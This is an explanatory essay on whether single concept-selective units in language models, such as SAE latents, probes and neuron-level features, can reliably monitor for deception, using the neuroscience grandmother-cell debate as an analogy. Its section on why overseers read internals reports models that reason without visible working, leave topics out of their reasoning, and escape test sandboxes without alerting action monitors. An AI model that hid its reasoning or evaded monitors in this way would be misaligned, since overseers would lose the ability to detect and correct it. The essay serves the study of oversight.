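# Whether Concept-Selective Units in Language Models Can Be Trusted for Safety Monitoring

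## Units, concepts and monitors

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, the network computes a very large number of intermediate values, called activations, which anyone with access to the model's inner workings can record as it runs. In mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, researchers try to work out what these activations represent. They have repeatedly found that some activations rise when the text concerns one particular concept and stay close to zero otherwise, much as some neurons in the human brain fire for one person or place.

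If one internal value rose whenever a model was deceiving its user or drawing on knowledge of how to make a pathogen, a developer could monitor that value and intervene. Whether this would work depends on what else makes the value rise and on what the developer can conclude when it stays low.

A *unit* is any single quantity that an observer can read off the network, and a *concept-selective unit* is one that responds strongly to one concept and little to the others that researchers have tested. Definitions of "concept" vary. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (Yan, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a property of the input that most people would recognise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines it more loosely as a reusable piece of information that stays the same across contexts, and allows for concepts in a network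 that people have no word for. The looser definition is more worrying for an overseer, because a model's own category could overlap with what people call deception without matching it.

### Neurons and superposition

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each token has a list of numbers, the residual stream, which the model's layers read and add to in turn. One part of each layer, the multi-layer perceptron, multiplies this list by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function and uses the outputs to update the stream. These outputs are the layer's neurons. A classic choice of function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Because the function acts on each number separately, there is some reason to hope that individual neurons mean something. No operation singles out individual positions in the residual stream,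 so a concept may be represented there by any combination of positions.

Barez and colleagues illustrate the ideal case with a neuron for "blue". Its value is large whenever the current token is "blue" and near zero otherwise, and raising or lowering it moves the model's output towards or away from blue things. Researchers call a neuron with a single meaning monosemantic. Most neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several different concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

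The leading explanation is superposition. A large model has probably learned far more concepts than any one of its layers has neurons, in which case the concepts cannot each have their own neuron, by the pigeonhole argument in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026). The paper illustrates this with three colours and two dimensions. Three arrows 120 degrees apart represent red, green and blue, and the horizontal and vertical axes represent the two neurons. If red points along the horizontal axis, the horizontal neuron has the value 1 for red and −0.5 for both green and blue. The vertical neuron has the value 0 for red, 0.87 for green and −0.87 for blue, so neither neuron represents only one colour.

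The network can still recover the colours by measuring how far its current state points along each arrow. With red alone present, the readings are 1 for red and −0.5 for the other two, and a ReLU sets the negative readings to 0. With red and green present, both of their readings drop to 0.5. With all three present, the arrows cancel and every reading is 0. Sharing therefore works as long as few concepts are present at once, a condition researchers call sparsity.

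*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) describes small networks trained to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When features appeared often, the networks represented only the two most important. When features were rare, the networks represented all five, using directions that pointed to the corners of a pentagon, and the features interfered with one another. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature that is fully present produces a false reading of about 0.31 on each of its neighbours, which a threshold has to filter out.

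Rare features are therefore the natural candidates for sharing directions, although *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that safety-critical ones may require cleaner directions. Text about nerve agents, or about a model's plans to mislead its developers, is presumably both rare and safety-critical, and nothing in ordinary training trains a model to keep such concepts separate so that overseers can monitor them.

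Superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even in networks that have more neurons than they need. They are also cautious about the underlying assumption that each concept corresponds to a single direction in activation space. That assumption holds in some settings and fails in others.

### Sparse autoencoders and linear probes

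A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a separate network meant to undo the sharing. It rewrites the model's activations as a weighted sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. The dictionary items are the SAE's *latents*, which many papers call features.

To train one, researchers pick a place in the model, such as the residual stream after a middle layer, run the model over a large body of text and collect the activation vector $h$ at every token. An encoder turns $h$ into a longer list of numbers:

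$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}})$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activity of one latent. If $h$ has 4,096 entries and the researchers choose an expansion factor of eight, there are 32,768 latents. A decoder then rebuilds the original vector as $\hat{h} = W_{\text{out}}z$, so that every latent contributes one fixed direction in proportion to its activity. Gradient descent, the standard procedure of many small corrections, adjusts both halves so as to make this quantity small on average:

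$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sum of all the latents' activities, multiplied by $\lambda$, a number the researchers choose. Raising $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction less accurate.

The penalty uses the sum of the latents' activities rather than the number of active latents because gradient descent needs a slope to follow. A tiny change in a latent's activity changes the sum but almost never changes the count. The SAE could lower the sum by shrinking every activity and lengthening the decoder's directions to compensate, so researchers usually fix the length of each direction at one. Even then, the penalty reduces the activity of latents that ought to be strongly active. Newer designs avoid this by, for instance,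 keeping only the $k$ largest activities at each token and setting the rest to zero.

Researchers name the latents only after this procedure, which does not itself refer to any concept. They gather the passages on which a latent is most active, and a person or another language model writes a short description of what the passages have in common. They can then check the description by having a model use it to predict where the latent will be active. Yan and colleagues regard this step as a bottleneck, and note that one prominent early project limited its detailed interpretation to 4,096 latents. The label "deception" on a latent is therefore a summary of its strongest examples, not a concept it was trained to detect.

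Barez and colleagues list several ways in which the dictionary can go wrong. In a poorly tuned SAE, 10 to 50% of the latents may never or almost never fire. Two SAEs that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half of their latents, with the rare and context-specific ones varying most. Absorption affects monitoring most directly. A latent for "starts with S" may not fire on the word "short" because a more specific latent for "short" has absorbed part of its direction. Training favors this because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active latent than for two. As a result, the general latent fails to fire on some inputs that fit its label.

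A linear probe comes at the same activations from the other end. Here researchers begin with the concept. They collect examples with and without it, label them, record the activations and fit a classifier:

$$\hat{y} = g(w \cdot h + b)$$

The weights $w$ and the offset $b$ come from the labelled examples, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. A quick way to get $w$ is to average the activations over the positive examples and subtract the average over the negative ones.

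Like a probe, an SAE latent is a weighted sum of all the entries of $h$ with a cut-off at zero. Training fits a probe's weights to labels that people supplied, but it fits a latent's weights to reconstruct everything the model was processing. Researchers discover any match between a latent and a human concept later, so an SAE can turn up concepts that nobody thought to look for. When the concept is already fixed, Barez and colleagues consider supervised methods such as probes more direct.

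A probe's high accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but the later layers may never use it. The probe may also have learned to detect something that merely accompanies the concept in the labelled examples. One check is to train a second probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well as the first, the first probe's accuracy is due more to its flexibility than to the model.

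### Why overseers want to read internals

Developers increasingly run language models as agents that carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision, but they cannot yet guarantee that an agent will behave as intended. The usual precaution is a monitor that can stop the agent before it does harm. Typically, one frontier model reviews another's actions and the reasoning text used to plan them, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

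A model's chain of thought has been unusually convenient for overseers because it is in ordinary language and sometimes contains a plain statement of intent. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended that developers invest in reading it, but warned that this misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity might be fragile. In May 2026, AISI's *Loss of Oversight* drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight could erode. That December, AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported from tests of frontier models before release that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

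凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit was about 6 minutes for the models AISI had tested earlier. Recent models are also better at leaving a specified topic out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no data on how often this happens unprompted.

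Monitoring only a model's actions has also become less reliable. AISI's simulated sandboxes are restricted environments that the model tries to escape. In the weakest one, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without triggering a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of episodes in which it refused. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misbehaviour requires long reasoning or is hard to hide, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

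There are reasons to expect this trend to continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces models' ability to reason without writing out the steps largely to better pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and to some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can also give a model more control over what its written reasoning reveals. Developers would find it hard to give up all of these methods.

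The same study says that an overseer can also examine activations. Even when a model solves a problem without writing anything down, its computation produces values that a developer can record. Barez and colleagues describe several kinds of monitor that use these values, including probes for malicious intent in a layer's activations and alerts that go off when an unexpected latent fires. They also warn that there are millions of latents to choose from, that legitimate reasoning can look suspicious, and that models may learn to hide what the monitor is meant to detect.

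### Alarms and all-clears

An overseer can use a unit as an alarm, taking its firing to mean that the act is happening, or as an all-clear, taking its inactivity to mean that the act is not happening. People easily move from one use to the other, but different evidence supports each.

Let $p$ be the share of cases in which the model really does the thing. Let $R$ be the unit's recall, the share of real cases on which it fires, and $F$ its false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases on which it fires by mistake. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the act is happening in each situation:

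$$P(\text{act} \mid \text{fires}) = \frac{pR}{pR + (1-p)F}$$

$$P(\text{act} \mid \text{silent}) = \frac{p(1-R)}{p(1-R) + (1-p)(1-F)}$$

Suppose a model gives a million answers, 100 of which are deceptive. Unit A fires on half of the deceptive answers and never on an honest one, so all 50 of its alarms are real, but it misses 50 deceptions. Unit B fires on every deceptive answer and on 5% of the honest ones. Any answer it doesn't fire on is honest, but it raises 50,095 alarms, of which about one in 500 is real, and a team that had to read them would soon stop. False positives therefore make a unit's alarms unreliable, especially when the behavior being monitored is rare, and misses make it unsafe to treat the absence of an alarm as proof that an answer is honest.

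A common summary score, the AUROC, does not show this. It is the probability that a monitor scores a random real case above a random harmless one, counting ties as half, so chance gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gets 1. Unit A gets 0.75 and unit B about 0.98, although A is a much better alarm. If a unit's activity varies by degree, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so the overseer has to know which job the unit is for before setting the threshold.

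All-clears tend to matter most when someone already has a suspicion. Suppose auditors think there is a 20% chance that a new model deceived them in a particular test, and unit A stayed silent throughout. That silence lowers the chance only to 11%. Repeating the test would help if the unit's misses were random, but if the unit never responds to a certain kind of deception, more silent runs of that kind add no evidence.

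Reviewers also discover false positives during routine work, when they check flagged cases and find nothing wrong, but misses produce no flags to check. To measure recall, researchers need real cases identified by other means, and such cases are hard to find for deception by a capable model.

### The inference in six premises

Researchers usually begin with an observation of the form "this unit fires for X". To get from there to "this unit is a reliable monitor for X", for both uses, takes six further premises. With deception as X, they are:

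1. The unit responds only to the concept. It stays quiet for honest mistakes, sarcasm and confidential business.
2. Researchers have tested the unit on enough other material to know that it responds to nothing else.
3. The unit responds to the concept in every form: in other words and other languages, deep inside a long task, and after the developer has trained the model further.
4. When the unit fires, the model is deceiving someone, and is not merely representing deception, as it might while summarising a spy novel or explaining why it refuses to lie.
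5. The model cannot deceive without the unit. No other route through the network produces the same behaviour while the unit is silent.
6. The unit detects deception better than simpler read-outs do, such as a linear probe on the same activations or a second model that reads the transcript.

An alarm is reliable only if the unit responds to nothing but its concept, the tests were broad enough to establish this, and representing the concept is good evidence that the model is acting on it. An all-clear needs none of these conditions, but the unit must respond to every form of the concept and the model must have no route that bypasses the unit. Comparison with simpler read-outs matters for both uses, because a unit could pass every other test and still give an overseer no reason to prefer it to a simpler probe.

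## Selectivity and the grandmother-cell dispute

The first of the six premises is that a unit responds only to its concept. Neuroscientists have argued about the same premise since the 1960s, and much of their disagreement turned out to be over what "only" and "its concept" mean. Any claim that a language model has a unit for deception has the same ambiguity.

### Selectivity, sparseness and local coding

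*Selectivity* is the degree to which a single unit responds to only one concept. *Sparseness* describes a whole population of units, and is higher when fewer of them respond to a given stimulus. In *local coding*, a single unit is enough to identify the concept, whereas in *distributed coding* an observer has to read many units together.

A code can be sparse and made of selective units without being local. Suppose each concept activates its own pair of neurons from a set of 100. There are 4,950 possible pairs, so the neurons can represent 4,950 concepts. The code is sparse because only 2% of the neurons respond to any one concept. Each neuron is also fairly selective, since it responds to only 99 concepts, or 2% of the total. But an observer who sees one neuron fire still has 99 candidates and needs to see the second neuron to identify the concept.

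The vocabulary is confusing because neuroscientists also speak of the "lifetime sparseness" of a single unit across many stimuli, which is really a measure of selectivity. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* gives a widely used formula for it:

$$S = \frac{1 - \dfrac{\left(\sum_i r_i/n\right)^2}{\sum_i r_i^2/n}}{1 - \dfrac{1}{n}}$$

Here $r_i$ is the unit's average response to stimulus $i$, and $n$ is the number of stimuli. The fraction in the numerator is the square of the average response divided by the average of the squared responses. If the unit responds equally to every stimulus, that fraction is 1 and $S$ is 0. If it responds to only one, the fraction is $1/n$ and $S$ is 1.

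Take three imaginary neurons and show each of them ten concepts:

| Spikes in response to the ten concepts | $S$ |
|---|---|
| 10 for one concept, 0 for the other nine | 1.00 |
| 10 for two concepts, 0 for the other eight | 0.89 |
| 10 for one concept, 2 for each of the other nine | 0.47 |

The neuron that responds to two concepts scores far higher than the one with a constant low background, but it is the worse detector. With a threshold of five spikes, the noisy neuron detects its concept without error, but no threshold separates two concepts that both produce ten spikes. The score also doesn't depend on what the stimuli are. A unit that responded to outright lies and to misleading omissions would get the same 0.89 as one that responded to lies and to detective stories, but only the first would help detect deception.

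### From gnostic units to grandmother cells

The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski made the first detailed proposal in a 1967 book. *Genealogy of the “Grandmother Cell”* (Gross, 2002) recounts that he started from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's discovery that cells at successive stages of the visual system respond to increasingly specific patterns. Konorski supposed that this progression continued until single neurons, which he called gnostic neurons, stood for faces, hands, emotional expressions or places. Some patients had lost the ability to recognise faces after damage to one part of the brain, which suggested to him that neurons of the same kind are grouped together.

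A few years later, Gross's laboratory found that some neurons in monkeys fired for hands and others for faces. This only partly supported Konorski, because even the most selective face cells usually also fired, more weakly, for several other faces. Gross therefore thought that a group of cells together more likely represented any particular face.

The term "grandmother cell" comes from a story that the neuroscientist Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969. In the story, a neurosurgeon named Akakhi Akakhievitch finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, whether seen from behind, upside down or in caricature. He destroys all of them in the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel. Afterwards, Portnoy still understands what a mother is but has lost the idea of his own. Akakhievitch then turns to the neurons that respond to grandmothers.

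The story has thousands of cells for one person, although critics have often attacked the idea that there is exactly one. It also makes the causal claim that destroying these cells destroys the concept. Gross defines a grandmother cell as a neuron that would respond only to a specific, complex and meaningful stimulus. His definition allows that many cells may respond in the same way, but it leaves out the causal claim.

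In 1972 Horace Barlow, who had studied "bug detectors" in the frog's retina, proposed that a small number of "cardinal" cells together represent what a person sees, because he thought a single cell could not represent every aspect of it. The name was a play on William James's "pontifical" cell, an imagined single cell to which consciousness is attached. Charles Sherrington had already rejected James's idea in favour of "a million-fold democracy". Barlow's proposal comes closest to what researchers later found in people.

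### The Jennifer Aniston neuron

*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) revived the dispute with recordings from eight patients with epilepsy that drugs did not control. Surgeons had implanted electrodes deep in the patients' brains for seven to ten days to find where the seizures began, and chose the locations by clinical need alone. The patients looked at pictures on a laptop while the electrodes recorded from the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala.

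The recordings came from wires thinner than a hair that stuck out of the electrodes' tips. Each wire picks up spikes from several neurons at once, so researchers use software to sort the spikes by shape. In *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, Rey, Ison and colleagues (2014) report detecting 17,439 spikes in one 16-minute recording. One neuron produced about 1% of them and responded selectively to a picture of the Taj Mahal, but nobody could have seen this in the unsorted signal. Sparse autoencoders also try to recover selective signals from a mixture, but spike sorting has the advantage that the spikes come from physically separate neurons.

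The 2005 experiment had two stages. In a screening session, patients saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, including some that the researchers had chosen after interviewing them. Each picture appeared six times for one second, and the patient pressed a key to say whether it showed a human face. The researchers then quickly worked out which pictures had made at least one unit respond, because electrodes can lose a neuron within hours. In the second session, the patients saw three to eight different pictures of each person or thing in those pictures, mixed with others, for an average of 89 pictures in total.

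Over 21 sessions, the researchers recorded 343 single neurons and 650 "multi-units", small groups of neurons that the software could not separate. A unit counted as responsive if, for at least one picture, its median number of spikes was at least two and more than five standard deviations above its average baseline. Only 132 of the 993 units were responsive, and on average they responded to 2.8% of the pictures.

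Quian Quiroga and colleagues then tested whether each responsive unit responded to the same person or thing across different pictures. They computed the AUROC with pictures of the unit's preferred person or thing as positives and all other pictures as negatives, then repeated the calculation 99 times with randomly chosen groups of pictures as the positives. They called a unit invariant if its original AUROC exceeded all 99 others. Fifty-one units passed, 39% of the responsive ones and about 5% of all those recorded, with a median AUROC of 0.94. Thirty-eight responded to people, six to landmarks, five to animals and two to food. Even among these 51 units, eight (about one in six) responded to two different individuals or objects.

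The most famous unit, a neuron in one patient's left hippocampus, responded to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, but not significantly to any of the other 80 pictures. It produced nearly five spikes on average between 300 and 600 milliseconds after her picture appeared, and was otherwise almost silent. Its AUROC was 1.00. Another patient had a neuron that responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in costume as Catwoman and her written name. Only eight of the 132 responsive units responded to one individual and to that individual's name but to no other name.

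The Aniston neuron's perfect score depended on counting pictures of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt as negatives, since the neuron did not respond to them. This was reasonable for the researchers' purpose, but someone who wanted to know whether Aniston was in a picture would have counted them as positives that the neuron missed. A unit that responds only to its concept can therefore still fail to detect that concept when it appears alongside something else.

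When the researchers repeated the experiment the next day with many more related pictures, the neuron also fired for Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the television series *Friends*, according to *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept*, a Scientific American article by three of the original team, Quian Quiroga, Fried and Koch. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* (Kubska and Kamiński, 2021) concludes that the neuron was probably responding to *Friends* rather than to Aniston, which would also fit the fact that it did not fire when she appeared with Pitt. The first day's results gave no reason to prefer that label.

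Another unit responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple in India. By asking the patient, the researchers learned that the patient took both buildings for the Sydney Opera House, so the unit was responding to one concept as the patient understood it, not two. An overseer who suspects a language model of deception cannot rely on the model's answers in the same way.

### What counts as a grandmother cell

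In a 2009 article, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued that neuroscientists had dismissed grandmother cells too quickly. Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, quotes the article's definition, in which a unit codes for one familiar thing, does not directly contribute to representing anything else, and has an output that an observer can interpret on its own. The definition therefore combines selectivity with local coding.

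The word "familiar" matters in Bowers's definition. In 2017, Le Chang and Doris Tsao reported that around 200 neurons in monkeys' brains jointly represented human faces, with each neuron responding to one dimension along which faces vary. Several researchers took this as refuting the grandmother-cell theory. Bowers replied in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells* that the monkeys did not know these people, and that no theory predicts a dedicated neuron for a stranger. Bowers also allows a grandmother cell to respond weakly to similar things, as long as only its own category drives it past a threshold. By this standard, the noisy neuron in the table above could qualify, but the neuron with two strong responses could qualify only if both belonged to one familiar category.

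In their 2010 reply, *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, Plaut and McClelland defend distributed coding and argue that a code is local or distributed only relative to a chosen set of things. Their example is an early model of reading, in which one layer has a unit for each letter in each position and the next has a unit for each word. The letter units are a local code for letters but a distributed code for words, because each word activates several letter units and each letter unit takes part in many words. The question of whether a network has a local code for deception is similarly incomplete until someone specifies the alternatives to deception.

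Plaut and McClelland's second objection is that recordings of a unit's activity cannot show whether the unit is dedicated to one word. In the reading model, the input "blur" strongly activates the unit for "blur" and partly activates the one for "blue". Even a dedicated unit is therefore active for other words, and its activity can look much like part of a distributed pattern. The unit is dedicated because the model's knowledge of the word lies in that unit's connections. If someone removes the unit for "time", the model no longer treats "time" as a word. They argue that Bowers was really making a claim about where knowledge lies, but supporting it with recordings of activity.

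They also doubt that "one thing" has a definite meaning. A person can recognise a piece of toast they have never seen before, so the unit that responds cannot represent that particular piece. If it represents toast in general, it loses distinctions between kinds of toast that sometimes matter. If every remembered piece has its own unit, recognising a new one depends on all of those units together, so the code is distributed. Bowers answered that the theory needs a unit only for each class of things that the person treats as equivalent. Someone who cannot tell one tulip from another needs only one tulip unit, and other neurons active at the same time could represent what makes each tulip look different. This answers the claim that there are too few neurons. But the boundaries of the class still have to be discovered for each unit, and an overseer needs to know them in advance.

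Quian Quiroga and Gabriel Kreiman, who also replied to Bowers in 2010, hold that the cells are sparse but are not grandmother cells. In 2005 the team had already cautioned that some units responded to more than one person or object, and that half an hour with a patient covers only a tiny part of what the patient knows. Quian Quiroga and colleagues added that if each neuron responded to only one picture, researchers would have been very unlikely to find it so quickly. The next section covers their estimates of how many things a typical cell responds to.

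In Scientific American, Quian Quiroga, Fried and Koch consider two definitions of a grandmother cell. If it is the only neuron that responds to its concept, finding one by chance among a billion neurons would be nearly impossible, so the fact that researchers found concept-selective neurons counts against this definition. If many neurons respond to the same concept and each responds to nothing else, the idea is plausible but unprovable, because nobody can test every other concept. A single unrelated response would refute it for a given neuron. The three report several neurons that responded to more than one person or character. A neuron that fired for Luke Skywalker also fired for Yoda, another fired for two basketball players, and another fired for Quian Quiroga and colleagues who had worked with the patient.

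A defender of grandmother cells can say that each of these neurons stands for a single concept, such as the Jedi, the basketball players or the visiting scientists. The three authors concede this and call the remaining question semantic. They prefer the name "concept cells" and add that when such a cell responds to two concepts, the two tend to be closely related. Bowers and his critics could therefore agree on how a neuron responds to a set of pictures and disagree only on what to call it.

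Roy widens the definition further by counting neurons that respond to categories such as animals or houses, on the grounds that categories are concepts too. He concludes that grandmother cells are common. Max Coltheart, commenting on Bowers's post, argues that a cell that responds to any category, however narrow, is by definition not a grandmother cell, because one's grandmother is an individual.

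Relabelling of this kind is harmless in a debate about the brain but risky in a monitor. Researchers can always widen a unit's label to cover everything the unit is known to respond to, which leaves the label with no known exceptions. Suppose a "deception" latent also fires on surprise parties and poker. Someone may rename it "hiding information from another person", and the new name may be right, but the overseer no longer has a monitor for deception specifically. A test of selectivity is informative only if researchers choose the label, and list the similar concepts that should not activate the unit, before they run the test.

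In *Grandmother cells*, Thomas and French (2016) call the arguments over definition hair-splitting. They accept that very narrowly tuned neurons exist and ask what those neurons do. They imagine a machine that serves pie, salad, noodles or steak according to a customer's medical readings. An extra output in the machine's network lights a lamp whose colour matches the dish. The lamp is perfectly selective, but nothing else in the machine depends on it, so removing it would not change the food.

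Their main evidence is an experiment in which researchers recorded 219 neurons in a monkey as it looked at pictures of trees and pictures of other things. A simple classifier could tell from the recordings which kind of picture the monkey had seen 83% of the time. When the researchers left out the 57 neurons that responded to only one of the two categories, the classifier did about as well as before. When they left out 49 others that responded to both categories but preferred one, it did much worse. Each selective neuron failed to respond to many of the pictures in its own category, while each broadly tuned neuron gave some evidence about every picture.

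This is weaker evidence about the monkey than Thomas and French take it to be. The researchers removed neurons from a data set, not from a brain, so the result shows what an outside observer could decode but not what the monkey was using. Thomas and French also point out that no patient on record has lost the ability to recognise just one person. But strokes and injuries usually destroy far more than a handful of cells, and the argument depends on cells for the same person lying close together. A small lesion that took away only a patient's ability to recognise one familiar face would count strongly against them.

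For monitoring, though, an outside observer's success is what matters. In the tree experiment, a small comparison, a read-out that combined many unselective units did better than selective units. The lamp would be a good monitor of what the machine is about to serve. It would stop being one if the machine began choosing dishes by a route that the lamp's inputs did not cover, and nobody could foresee that change from the lamp's record of correct colours.

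### Selective units in artificial networks

For a long time, people cited artificial networks as evidence against grandmother cells. In Discover, the science writer Carl Zimmer (2009) compared a face-recognition network to a football crowd holding up coloured squares to form pictures. He wrote that one person may hold up the same colour in many different pictures, and that no single processor in the network responds to only one face.

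Bowers came to think that this depends on the network's task. With Ivan Vankov, Markus Damian and Colin Davis, he argued in a 2014 article that selective units let a network hold several items in memory at once. Suppose that four units represent four words. The first word switches on units 1 and 2, the second 3 and 4, the third 1 and 3, and the fourth 2 and 4. The network can identify each word on its own, but the first and second together switch on all four units, and so do the third and fourth, so the network cannot distinguish the two pairs. Researchers call this the superposition catastrophe. Bowers and his co-authors trained a network to hold several words at once over the same units, and it developed units for individual letters and words. The more words it had to hold together, the more such units it learned.

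The colour example in the previous section fails in the same way when all three colours are present. Bowers's argument applies only partly to language models, because a transformer can also keep items apart by using a separate list of numbers for each token. It may therefore have less need to give each concept its own unit.

In 2021, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, by Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI, described units that looked like concept cells in CLIP, a large network trained to match pictures with captions. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, to the written word "spider" and to Spider-Man, in costume or in drawings. Another responded most strongly to Donald Trump and more weakly to associates such as Mike Pence. The researchers themselves compared these units with the 2005 neurons, and the same dispute over labels applies to them. The spider neuron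 might represent one broad concept or two closely related ones.

When researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. The Halle Berry neuron was striking because it responded to her name as well as her picture, but a monitor with the same property could respond to a mention of something as if the thing itself were present.

The best-known selective unit in a language model is a latent that was active when text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic reported it in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), after training sparse autoencoders, the largest with about 34 million latents, on a middle layer of the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model. The latent responded to mentions in several languages and to photographs of the bridge, although they had trained the autoencoder on text alone. When the researchers forced its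 activity far above the normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

To check the label, Templeton and colleagues sampled passages at different levels of the latent's activity and had another model grade how well each passage matched it. When the latent was strongly active, the passage nearly always referred to the bridge, but when it was weakly active, the connection was often looser. The latent's selectivity therefore depended on the threshold, as with the noisy neuron in the table. They mainly tested whether the bridge was present when the latent was active and whether changing the latent changed the model's behaviour. Neither test measured how often a text mentioned the bridge while the latent was inactive.

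*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, January 2026) reports a more systematic search, though in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data and doesn't work on language. Knauer and Rodner examined all 2,304 neurons in its twelve layers. They gave the model records from a hospital emergency department and used diagnostic codes as the concepts.

For each neuron $i$ and diagnosis $j$, they first measured how much the neuron's activity reveals about whether the patient has the diagnosis. They then found $p_{ij}$, the share of all neurons that reveal at least as much, and turned it into a score, $s_{ij} = -\log p_{ij}$, that is high when few neurons do as well. The neuron's selectivity for the diagnosis is that score as a share of its scores for all the diagnoses:

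$$\text{selectivity}_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij}}{\sum_c s_{ic}}$$

A neuron informative about only one diagnosis would score 1. The highest score Knauer and Rodner found was 0.73, for a neuron in the last layer associated with congenital malformations, and they concluded that the model had no grandmother cells they could identify. That neuron's result was far beyond what chance would produce under their assumptions, but the best neuron's result was not statistically significant on two of their four prediction tasks.

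Knauer and Rodner's figures also show that the most selective neuron need not be the most informative. The neuron with a selectivity of 0.73 ranked fifth among the 2,304 for informativeness about congenital malformations, with a score of 6.13. On a different task, the neuron most informative about transport accidents had a selectivity of only 0.30, because it was also informative about other diagnoses. Someone looking for a monitor would have to decide whether to search for selectivity or informativeness. Knauer and Rodner also warn that their measure covers only the concepts on the list, and that a shorter list tends to give higher values.

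### From a selective unit to a warranted claim

Suppose researchers find a latent that fires strongly on deceptive text and scores close to 1 on a selectivity index. When it fires above the threshold they used, this points to deception rather than to any other concept on their list. If the list was long and included close neighbours such as fiction, sarcasm and honest error, an overseer has reason to look at the answers this latent flags and to prefer it to one that also fires on text about poker.

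The overseer cannot yet estimate how many alarms will be real, because most of what a deployed model handles was not in any test set. When the latent does not fire, that is only weak evidence that the model is not lying, since a latent that fired on one lie in fifty and on nothing else could score just as high on the selectivity index.

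## How sampling makes units look more selective than they are

A claim that a unit responds only to its concept always rests on a sample. Researchers test a limited number of units with a limited number of stimuli, often chosen because some unit has already responded to them. This can mislead them in three ways. If they use too few stimuli, they will miss most of the other concepts a unit responds to. If they name a unit after whatever made it fire, the name depends partly on what they happened to show it. And if they record too few units, one unit can look like the place where a brain or model stores a concept, even though many unrecorded units respond to it too.

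### What eighty silent pictures prove

The Jennifer Aniston neuron did not respond significantly to 80 other pictures. Suppose that a cell responds to 0.5% of the concepts a person knows, and that the 80 pictures are a random draw from those concepts. Each picture then leaves the cell silent with probability 0.995, and all 80 do so with probability

$$0.995^{80} \approx 0.67$$

If the person knows 20,000 concepts, this cell responds to about 100 of them. Yet once researchers have found one, there is a two-in-three chance that 80 further pictures will reveal none of the others. A true grandmother cell, which responds to only one concept, would not respond to any of those pictures. That result is therefore only 1.5 times as likely with a grandmother cell as with a cell that responds to 100 concepts. Researchers would need about 600 pictures to reduce the chance of missing all the other concepts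 to 5%.

The picture sets used in experiments are probably less informative than a random draw. The concepts that activate a concept cell tend to be related, as Aniston and her co-star Lisa Kudrow are, so a set of unrelated celebrities and landmarks mostly leaves out the pictures most likely to activate the cell.

### Screening and silent cells

Experimenters find these cells in a screening session, then build the main test around the pictures that evoked a response. Rey and colleagues explain that they adapt the 100 or so screening pictures to each patient, because the cells respond most readily to what matters to that person. Pictures of relatives and of the researchers running the experiment are most likely to evoke a response, followed by celebrities and then strangers.

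This choice of pictures makes the cells look less selective than they would on a random sample of everything the patient knows. But naming a cell after the picture that activated it makes the name depend on which pictures were shown. If a cell responds to 0.5% of concepts, a screening set of 100 pictures contains an average of only 0.5 concepts that activate it. When researchers do find one, the cell may respond to others that weren't in the set, and with different pictures it might have been called a Stonehenge neuron.

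Electrodes also miss most of the cells around them. An electrode registers a neuron only when the neuron spikes, and the sorting software needs enough spikes of a similar shape to tell that neuron from its neighbours. If a cell spikes only a handful of times in half an hour, its spikes may be lost in the noise or mistaken for another cell's. In one part of the hippocampus, as many as 120 to 140 neurons can lie within range of a tetrode (a bundle of four fine wires), but researchers typically identify only one to five units per electrode.

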